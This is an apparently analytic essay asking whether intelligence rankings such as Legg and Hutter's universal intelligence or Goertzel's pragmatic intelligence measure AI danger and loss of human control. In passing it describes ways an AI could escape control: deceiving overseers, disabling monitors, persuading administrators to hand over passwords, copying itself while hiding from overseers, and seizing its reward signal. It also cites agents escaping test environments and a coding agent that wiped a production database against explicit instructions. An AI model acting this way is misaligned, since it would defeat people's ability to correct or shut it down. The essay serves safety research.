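# Can a ranking of intelligence capture what makes an AI dangerous?

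## What the question asks

An intelligence metric is a rule that scores agents and ranks them from least to most intelligent. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a chess program, or an AI model that books flights. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from, including other agents. Intelligence metrics matter to AI safety because one of the field's best-known arguments is that once AI systems are sufficiently more intelligent than people, people will not be able to control them. Researchers disagree about whether any such ranking measures the property that makes an AI system dangerous.

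### The basic argument

In its barest form the argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become more intelligent than people.
2. Some of those systems have goals that conflict with people's goals.
3. When two sides conflict, the more intelligent side prevails.
4. People lose control.

Ngo (2020) made a fuller version of the argument, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a very broad range of tasks.) Ngo argued that people control the planet because of their intelligence, and that after building something more intelligent they might become only its second most powerful species. This version has stricter premises than the one above, because the systems have to be much more intelligent than people and also be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. Even then, Ngo claimed only a significant chance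 of the bad outcome without a concerted effort to prevent it. Ngo concluded that whether such systems would gain control of humanity's future also depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate, none of which is a measure of intelligence.

The usual reason for expecting conflicting goals is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a system could be superb at all three and have no final goal except counting grains of sand. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid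 may not stay intelligent for long. A companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains why even a harmless-looking goal could lead to conflict, since money, influence and staying switched on are useful for nearly any goal.

Not everyone accepts the orthogonality thesis. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), discusses an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They argue that only a richer sort of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals, would threaten humanity, and that a system with that ability would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that history offers examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. That seems right, though the evidence covers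 only humans. In any case, the thesis concerns only what is possible, so it leaves open which goals the systems people actually build will have, and a high rank for intelligence does not guarantee good goals or bad ones.

The case for using an intelligence metric to judge danger rests on the claim that the more intelligent side prevails. Everitt, Lea and Hutter argue in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that the metric Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 "measures what matters for control", and that when two agents of significantly different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. (Hutter is an author of both the metric and the review.) Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, holds a similar view. After AI agents had escaped their test environments and caused real damage in 2026, he told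 Matt Egan of CNN that as these systems get smarter, they will be increasingly able to escape control.

Hinton allows an exception, a mother and her baby, which he calls the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). "Only" is surely too strong, since plenty of executives answer to boards they could outthink. But the example is useful because the baby gets its way through what the mother cares about.

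Defenders of the argument tend to cite humanity's own position as evidence. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with a later book, credited human dominance to brains rather than muscles or teeth, and other writers add that people decide the fate of chimpanzees and not the reverse. But the step from intelligence to dominance is a claim that needs its own support. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a premise-by-premise map of the later book, lists it separately from the orthogonality thesis, as the premise that a superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on Earth under its control. A ranking of intelligence covers at most the cognitive means in that premise.

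How much content the claim has also depends on what "intelligent" means. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly not for success at achieving objectives. Under that definition, whether the more intelligent side wins is a factual question. Legg and Hutter's metric measures success at achieving goals, so if the tests include conflicts, the claim becomes partly true by definition. A commenter on Ngo's essay complained of this and wanted a definition that left open whether being smarter always helps. The commenter gave the example of an agent that earns more trust because it can prove it is dumber.

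### One score from many results

A metric combines many results into one number. Suppose two agents take three tests, in coding, mathematics and deceiving a monitor, each with a top score of 100. Agent A gets 90, 90 and 15, and Agent B gets 60 on all three. The plain average puts A ahead, 65 to 60, but if the deception test counts twice, B leads, 60 to 52.5. Whoever designs the metric chooses the weights, and somebody worried about losing control of an AI system has reason to give deception more weight than somebody looking for a programmer would.

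Comparison is still possible. Carlsmith grants that intelligence has many dimensions but points out that houses do too, and a mansion can still be a better place to live than a shack. The example works because the mansion is better in nearly every respect, so it ranks higher under almost any weighting.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has the same feature. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* takes it from his 2014 book: a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". Even a very strong chess program does not qualify, because chess is one domain. A system that did qualify would outrank people on practically any sensible metric. Below that level, it is harder to rank systems that far exceed people at some tasks and trail them at others, because the order can depend on how the tasks are weighted, as it did for A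 and B.

An order also omits the size of the gaps between agents, which a scale would include. The Mohs list that geologists use for minerals is an order. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10 because each scratches the one before it. Instruments that measure hardness directly put corundum at about twice the hardness of topaz and diamond at roughly four times that of corundum, but someone with only the Mohs list couldn't tell that the second gap is larger.

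The risk argument usually needs gaps. Bostrom's definition has "greatly exceeds", Ngo's premise has "much more intelligent", and Everitt, Lea and Hutter limit their claim to agents whose intelligence is "significantly different". A bare order gives none of these phrases a clear meaning. Bales and colleagues make a related point about the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems will design better AI systems, which will design better ones still. One influential version assumes that the capacity to design intelligent systems, C, grows in proportion to the intelligence available, I. In symbols,

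C(t) = a × I(t),

where t is time and a is a positive constant. If intelligence has no more structure than an order, then one amount can be larger than another but never a times larger, and the equation is meaningless. Bales and colleagues regard this as an open and neglected question, not as a refutation.

### Three jobs for a metric

People might want a metric to rank agents, to predict who would win a conflict, or to mark the level at which a system becomes dangerous. A metric can do one of these and fail at another. The Mohs scale ranks minerals and also predicts which of any two will scratch the other, because geologists built it from scratch tests. But it doesn't predict that a steel hammer will shatter a diamond, which ranks far higher than steel.

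An average over AI tests could mislead in the same way. It might rank models well enough for a company choosing software but predict the outcome of a conflict poorly, because that outcome might depend on one ability that the average gives little weight, such as evading a monitor.

Marking a danger level is even harder than forecasting a particular contest, where the opponents and conditions are known, because the level has to hold for opponents and conditions that nobody has specified yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, severe loss of control would require three things together. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control. It must also have a propensity to use them harmfully. Propensity means how often a system behaves in some way, as opposed to whether it can. Finally, people must deploy the system where it has, or can gain, the access and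 opportunity to cause harm.

One company might use a model to answer customers' questions in a chat window, while another lets the same model rent cloud computers and run code on them, which gives it opportunities to copy itself that the chat window does not. Its intelligence score is the same at both companies, but the danger is different. Even apart from where a model is used, experts do not agree on what combination of capabilities would be enough to make it dangerous, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that capabilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well.

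A cut-off has the modest advantage of needing only a ranking. "Nothing that scores above this model" is a usable rule. But people need a scale to know how close the next model is to the cut-off.

### What human control means

Human control is people's ability to correct, restrict or shut down a system, even if it acts against them. A system could outwit or resist that control by deceiving the people in charge, disabling a monitor, persuading somebody to grant it more access, or copying itself to computers its developer cannot reach.

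Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare with several others, concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to make no changes. The European definition arguably covers that case, but the stricter one does not, because people regained control easily.

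The same review found no agreement on how intelligent a system must be before people could lose control of it. Some writers require a system more intelligent than humans and others require superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Writers also disagree about whether there is a sharp line. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), older work treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not. A single danger mark fits that view much better than it fits newer work, which treats loss of control as a matter of degree. One recent scheme, for example, has warning levels from 0 to 5.

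Control is also distinct from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) treat perfect alignment as sufficient for control but not necessary, since good enough safeguards may keep a misaligned system under control. So a system could rank above its overseers in intelligence, have goals opposed to theirs, and still remain under their control.

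People can also lose control of AI without a contest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts two kinds of loss of control: AI systems actively undermining control measures, and people passively giving control up. In the second case, firms and governments hand over decisions because of competition or trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Even a metric that forecast every conflict perfectly would miss this case, because it involves no conflict.

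Where there is a contest, the opponent might be one person at a keyboard, an organisation with security staff and monitoring software, or humanity acting together. A system that can fool a tired moderator may have no chance against a government. Comparing one model with one person also tells us little about a conflict between groups. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations, although human abilities still limit what those groups can do. The AI side may also be a group, because software is easy to copy, and Bales and colleagues point out that many cooperating copies might seize substantial power through numbers alone.

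### The views in dispute

Legg and Hutter propose a measure called universal intelligence, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. A related definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, so the difficulty of the goals counts as well as the rate of success. Some writers think the danger lies in power, the ability to change one's environment, including through resources, authority and other people's cooperation, and that intelligence is just one source of it. Others think the danger comes from a combination of strategic skill (planning and acting well against opponents who respond), access to tools and resources, and conflicting goals. These are close to the conditions in Carlsmith's argument. Bales and colleagues argue that the case for concern doesn't require a unified notion of general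 intelligence, only systems that are highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power.

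## Intelligence as average success across environments

Of the available metrics, universal intelligence is the most plausible measure of what makes an AI system hard to control. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn that definition into a formula. Controlling something means making it turn out the way you want, so a good measure of achieving goals should be close to a good measure of control.

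Everitt, Lea and Hutter argue along these lines in their *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The more intelligent an agent is, the more control it will have over the parts of its environment relevant to its goals. Agents with conflicting goals want control of the same things, so a significantly more intelligent one should usually win. If AI systems keep getting more intelligent while their goals differ from people's, the systems will probably at some point achieve their goals at people's expense. Everitt, Lea and Hutter make this argument in one paragraph and don't prove the step about conflict.

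A defender of universal intelligence could also argue that a conflict with humanity would test an agent in many ways. It might range over persuasion, money, engineering and computer security, and people would change tactics whenever they were losing. Such a conflict would favour an agent that learns quickly in unfamiliar surroundings over one with a fixed set of tricks, and universal intelligence rewards that kind of learning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) points out that the environments in the definition include ones containing biological intelligences, provided a computer could simulate them. The average therefore includes conflicts with people, though this does not settle how much weight they get.

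### How the score works

On each turn, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing one head every time is the best strategy if the coins are fair, and wins half the rounds, but a good player will eventually notice if they are biased and change the guess. Almost any game, test or problem fits this pattern.

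An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. The parts are:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1, so that the sum stays finite.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program, because a simple loop can print it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results.
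- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong in an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motive for the definition. Even if the razor is a good guide to what an agent should believe, it doesn't follow that simple environments matter most to somebody worried about losing control of an AI.

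The formula gives every agent a single number, so any two agents can be compared. Legg and Hutter check that the resulting order looks sensible. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, and its score rises again if it remembers more of the past or plans an extra step ahead. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below even the simple table-keeper because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment with a small weight.

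AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised before the metric existed, ranks highest. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with probabilities that match the weights in the formula. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the environments that made what it saw more likely. Then it considers all the futures its actions might lead to and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can score higher, because AIXI maximises the same weighted average that the formula measures. But Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment.

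Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program that might describe it, and no general method can tell which of those programs will ever finish running. AIXI relies on the same weights, so nobody can build it either. Legg and Hutter don't think this disqualifies the definition, because a researcher can estimate the score by testing an agent on a large sample of environments.

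Of the missing scores, the human one matters most for the risk argument. In 2007, Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. They said that only experiments could settle the question. In 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter said that every AI system at the time ranked below people, because each worked only in a narrow domain. They may well have been right, but they cited no measurement. If the earlier suspicion was correct, some algorithms already outranked people in 2007, and people had no trouble controlling them.

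### Three environments

A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5875. B's is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.4625. So A is more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three environments.

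Swapping the complexities of environments 1 and 3, without changing the agents, gives environment 3 a weight of 0.5 and environment 1 a weight of 0.125. A's score falls to 0.2875 and B's rises to 0.65, so B is now the more intelligent agent by a wide margin.

Suppose environment 3 is the conflict with humans. With the original weights, A ranks first even though it scores 0.1 in the conflict and B scores 0.9. A safety team that used the ranking to decide which agent needed tighter restrictions would pick the wrong one. With the swapped weights, the team would pick the right one, but only because the conflict now has the largest weight, since neither agent's ability to fight people has changed. The team needs the conflict scores in the bottom row of the table, which the total doesn't show.

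A lead of more than 0.75 would show that A is also ahead in environment 3, because environments 1 and 2 have a combined weight of 0.75 in the original version. A's actual lead is 0.125, which is too small to show this.

With realistic weights, the lead would have to be close to the maximum possible. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which seems too short to describe a world with people in it. An environment that needs 100 bits has a weight of 2^(−100), or less than one part in 10^30. An agent could go from certain victory to certain defeat in that environment with almost no change in its score. Counting variations on the same conflict would increase their combined weight, but variations on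 other environments would add weight too.

The weights also undervalue knowledge of human beings. Knowing what persuades people and how their computers work would help an AI system a great deal in a fight over control. But it would add very little to the system's score, because the simple environments that dominate the score contain neither people nor their computers.

However, some formidable opponents do appear in fairly simple environments, because complexity depends on a program's length and not on how long it takes to run. A perfect chess player, for example, has quite a short program that tries every possible line of play to the end, although no real computer could finish running it. A high-scoring agent has to cope with such opponents. Human opponents are messier, and nobody knows of a short program for them.

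### The choice of reference machine

The definition allows the swap in the example because the length of a program depends on the language you write it in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. An environment that takes three bits to describe on one of them may take one bit on another.

For many purposes, the choice of reference machine hardly matters. Any of these machines can imitate any other using an interpreter, a fixed program that translates between them, so changing machines changes a complexity by at most the interpreter's length. But universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent when it weights environments, so a 20-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine can change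 which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

Eight years later Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They pick any computable agent, for instance one that does nothing. Then they construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as you act as the chosen agent would, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. An AIXI that uses this machine will do nothing, as long as doing nothing promises more than some tiny reward. It never discovers its mistake, because checking would mean risking hell. By the same method they can make AIXI copy an agent that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse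 than guessing by coin flip.

Three results about the ranking follow:

- If you build AIXI on a bad machine and score it on an ordinary one, it can come as close as you like to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter title this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid".
- If you leave AIXI alone and change the machine used for scoring, AIXI can score almost 0 while the best agent scores almost 1. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment that punishes AIXI's first move for ever and rewards any other first move for ever.
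- Any computable agent, including the one that does nothing, can come as close as you like to the top score on some machine.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Each reference machine gives a complete ranking of all agents, but the ranking depends on which machine is chosen. Two laboratories using different machines could disagree about which of two systems is more intelligent, even if both calculated correctly.

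The usual reply is that these machines are unnatural and that people should use natural ones. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity. There is some evidence that this works. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated test environments by running random programs on a simple machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. It was the first and only machine they tried, which they took as a hopeful sign that there was nothing special about it, though they acknowledged that it was a single data point.

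Nobody has managed to define "natural". Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt, looking for a weighting of all reference machines based on how easily they imitate one another, but no stable weighting exists. Another idea is to admit only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter point out that this moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Some of their bad machines are also close to ordinary ones. A bad machine that makes AIXI obey whenever obedience promises a reward above 0.001 needs an interpreter of at most ten bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The interpreter the ordinary machine needs to imitate the bad one gets longer with the complexity of the agent that AIXI has to copy, so it stays short when that agent does nothing.

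Other defenders would repair AIXI, which does badly on a bad machine because it never explores. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that learn alongside other agents, notes that adding a good method of exploration eases the problem. This doesn't fix the metric, because somebody can still choose a scoring machine on which the improved agent does badly. Exploration also has risks. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that explores enough to perform well in the long run on any machine, but it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

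A third reply, which I think is the most sensible, is to accept that the choice of machine reflects background knowledge and try to choose well. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice, and that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for our world. They suggest giving more weight to tasks of "current and future human interest", or training a system on as much data from interesting sources as people can collect. They use universal intelligence as a guide to thinking about increasingly broad sets of tasks, and say they do not mean it literally.

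Letting people choose the weights by what interests them gives up much of what made the metric attractive. Legg and Hutter had criticised ordinary intelligence tests because the result depends on how the designers weight different kinds of problems, and they turned to the theory of computation to avoid relying on human preferences. If people choose the weights, the metric has the same problem as the ordinary tests. That may be fine for measuring progress in AI. To measure danger, somebody would have to decide how much a conflict with people should count, because the formula doesn't specify it.

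### From a high average to one conflict

Even if everybody agreed on a reference machine, the higher-ranked of two agents wouldn't necessarily win when they meet. The table-keeping agent outranks Deep Blue but would lose to it at chess. Genewein and colleagues also accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is certain to do better only as the set of tasks gets broader.

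A defender of this definition will answer that a fight for control of the world would not have fixed rules, as chess does. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player and Deep Blue would be useless. In an open-ended conflict, the more flexible agent can change the rules itself or unplug its opponent. This is a good reason to expect breadth to help, though it helps less in a conflict that depends on one narrow ability, such as evading a monitor.

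Legg and Hutter separate intelligence from success in any one situation. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note, an intelligent player has worked out that yes always wins the money and says it again, but this time the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said no and survived. The example is meant to show that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what you know, even if that choice then fails.

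In most environments, a trap like the one at the 13th note would be a rare accident, but an opponent can set one on purpose. For example, people who wanted to catch a misbehaving AI system could let it get away with small things until it expected to keep getting away with them. High average success gives an agent some protection against bad luck, but much less against someone who studies it and looks for the situation it handles worst.

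Leike and Hutter prove that whenever one agent does better than another in some environment, the second does better in a different one. Once the two agents first act differently, this other environment rewards the second agent's choice forever and gives nothing for the first's. The result applies even to AIXI. So no score, however high, rules out that people could find or create such an environment for a real AI system, though the proof doesn't show that they could.

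The formula also doesn't include matches between agents. If A meets B, each is part of the other's environment, so the encounter involves two different environments, and each is a tiny part of one agent's total. The sum leaves out encounters between two AIXIs entirely, because it includes only computable environments and an environment that contains AIXI isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's shortcomings, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to remedy it by letting agents reason about others like themselves.

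Another shortcoming they list is that AIXI can't treat itself as part of its environment. This matters particularly for human control, because people who wanted to regain control of an AI system would try to shut down its computers or alter its code. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards. The framework can represent a shutdown as a world in which the rewards stop, but not an opponent who rewrites the agent. It also leaves out opponents who inspect an agent before deciding how to treat it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter mention in another context that an agent might want to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be readier to deal with it. Two agents that always behave identically get the same score, even if people would trust only one of them.

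A later paper co-authored by Hutter is more careful about conflict. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent may take control of the signal that rewards it. They assume that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. That condition matters, because no amount of intelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. Genewein and colleagues likewise deny that a superintelligence would be all-powerful, since experiments take time, measurements have limited precision and building things uses energy and materials. They add that, even given these limits, it isn't easy to say which particular feats are out of reach. So it remains an open question whether people could hold a position against which a superintelligence can't win.

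Everitt, Lea and Hutter's claim that the more intelligent agent typically wins is strongest when the gap in intelligence is enormous. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years and the technology of 2010, on virtually any task. If the tasks include outmanoeuvring people, such a system is better at that by definition, so the formula adds nothing. When two agents are each better at some things, a change of reference machine can reverse their ranking, and the claim depends on whether agents that do well in general also tend to do well in conflicts. That is plausible, since learning and planning help with both. But it is an empirical claim about the agents people build, and results from head-to-head play are better evidence for it than any theorem about averages.

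## Intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments

An agent's universal intelligence depends mostly on how well it does in very simple environments. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, instead defines intelligence as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", a definition Legg and Hutter quote from a 2006 work.

The physicist Max Tegmark defines intelligence in *Life 3.0* (2017) as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". He argues that a single number such as an IQ can't measure intelligence, because there are many possible goals. A program that only plays chess is neither more nor less intelligent than one that only plays Go. A third program is more intelligent than both if it does at least as well as they do on every goal and better on one or more. Under this rule, many pairs of agents can't be ranked against each other.

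In 2023, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI used Goertzel's phrase to define "agenticness" rather than intelligence. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a system has more agenticness the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", where adaptability means coping with unexpected circumstances. Working well without a supervisor is different from getting around one, although limited supervision sounds close to a loss of human control. For example, a night nurse who never needs help may still follow every instruction the hospital gives.

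### Separate weights for environments and goals

Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment, because the environment provides the reward. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) separates the two. It defines a goal as a rule that assigns rewards based on the history of events, so one environment can have many goals. For example, an agent on an office network could have the goal of fixing bugs or stealing passwords.

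An agent's score, which Goertzel calls its pragmatic general intelligence, is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T),

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and stretches of time T. The parts are:

- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal within that environment.
- τ(g, μ, T) is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging the goal, and 0 if it isn't. A minute is long enough for a chess puzzle but not for starting a business.
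- V(π, μ, g, T) is the total reward the agent can expect from pursuing the goal in that environment for that long.

The complaint that simple environments dominate the score need not apply to this formula, because ν can be any set of weights that add up to 1. With infinitely many environments, the weights must still approach zero eventually, but whoever sets them can choose where they start to shrink, and could put nearly all the weight on environments that take millions of bits to describe.

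However, the formula does not require the goals or environments to be complex. Goertzel (2021) explains in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that complexity is "gauged by the assumed measures" ν and γ. If somebody gave all the weight to noughts and crosses, the formula would still give every agent a score.

Even people who agree to favour complex environments can get opposite rankings. Suppose a puzzle has a weight of 0.1 and an office network has 0.9. Within the network, fixing bugs has a weight of 0.8 and taking over the administrators' accounts has 0.2. Multiplying the weights gives this table:

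| Environment and goal | Combined weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle: solve it | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Network: fix bugs | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Network: take over accounts | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A scores 0.756 and B scores 0.626. If the two goals in the network swap weights, A falls to 0.324 and B rises to 0.734. The complex environment has 90% of the weight in both cases, so the ranking depends on who sets the weights of the goals within it.

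Giving every goal the same weight doesn't avoid the choice. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) point out that any course of action that serves some goals will harm opposite ones. If one goal gives a reward of r on each turn and its opposite gives 1 − r, the average of the two is one half whatever the agent does, so if every goal has an opposite with the same weight, all agents get the same score.

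*Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) outlines one possible source of weights, an "Embodied Communication Prior" meant for agents that have bodies and interact socially. This might make interactions with other agents count for more in the score, though these include teaching and cooperating as well as fighting. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that any real intelligence with limited resources will partly reflect the tasks and environments in which it arose. This is a good reason to use human tasks when comparing AI systems with people, but a weaker one when the concern is danger, because an AI system's advantage might lie in something no person does, such as coordinating ten thousand copies of itself.

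A second version of the formula divides each reward by the computing resources the agent used to get it. Legg and Hutter had rejected this kind of adjustment as "either superfluous, or wrong", since people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. The adjustment would mislead a security team, because a system that needs a whole data centre to take over the accounts would score poorly even if it succeeded. Low resource use matters more if somebody can run many copies, and in that case the team needs to know how many.

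### Goals, plans and environments

A goal can be simple while the plan for achieving it is complicated. "Win this game of Go" is a one-line goal that needs a long series of good moves. A goal can also be complicated to state but easy to achieve. Seating 300 wedding guests according to a seating plan means meeting a long list of requirements, but anyone who can read name cards can do it.

The complexity of an AI system's goal is a poor guide to the threat the system poses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats a goal with constraints, such as "achieve X without letting Y happen", as more complex than the same goal without them. By that standard, "raise profits without breaking the law or misleading customers" is more complex than "raise profits", yet most people would be more worried about a system that had the simpler goal. A system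 able to manage the constrained goal could presumably manage the unconstrained one too, so the ability to manage complex goals may still be worth measuring.

Skill at complicated planning is a better candidate for what makes an AI dangerous. A system with the simple goal of staying switched on might have to earn money, rent computers, copy itself and keep its overseers from noticing, in the right order, and planning skill would help it a great deal. But short plans can work too. If one well-written email persuades an administrator to hand over a password, a more elaborate scheme only gives people more chances to catch the system.

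An environment can be complex because of its physics or because other agents in it respond to an agent's actions. Weather is extremely complicated, but forecasting a storm doesn't change its course. A security team that discovers an intruder's plan, however, will change the passwords. Weinbaum and Veitas suggest in a footnote that Goertzel may have had other agents in mind when he wrote of complex environments. But he defines complexity more broadly, as having a rich variety of patterns, so a rainforest would count as complex even if nothing in it opposed the agent.

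Some contests have almost no complexity apart from the opponent. In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. A player facing a biased coin can learn the bias and exploit it, but a person watching for habits can exploit any predictable pattern in the player's own choices. An agent could therefore be excellent at controlling a chemical plant and poor at this game, although the plant is far more complex.

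The other agents in a complex environment may be colleagues or customers who want the system to succeed. The environment is a contest only if some agents have goals that conflict with the system's. A score for performance across complex environments combines results from contests with results from other environments.

### Four scores instead of one

Goertzel also defines an agent's breadth, which depends on how evenly its success is spread over different situations. He describes breadth as largely independent of how successful the agent is, so even he uses more than one number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and don't combine their numbers at all. They give each system a profile, with a level from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

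- Autonomy is how far the system can act without outside direction. The scale adapts the one that engineers use for self-driving cars.
- Efficacy is how much the system can affect its environment, adjusted for how much that environment matters to people.
- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, at level 0, to generating new goals without limit, at level 5. A system at level 4 can balance many subgoals and put them in order.
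- Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

The examples include a Waymo self-driving car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic language model) with access to tools such as a web browser.

| Dimension | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 4 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 2 | 3 |

The car drives itself through real traffic, where mistakes may be irreversible, but it can only drive. The model can write, analyse and use a computer, and it mostly affects the world through people who act on what it produces. Neither outranks the other under Tegmark's rule. Nobody has shown that one step of autonomy is worth one step of generality, so the car's higher total when the levels are added up, 14 to the model's 13, is meaningless.

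Efficacy is the most useful of the four for judging danger, because it depends partly on access. An agent with little influence over a physical environment is rated level 3, the same as one with moderate influence that has to work through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and where it is deployed. An intelligence score would not reflect those differences in access.

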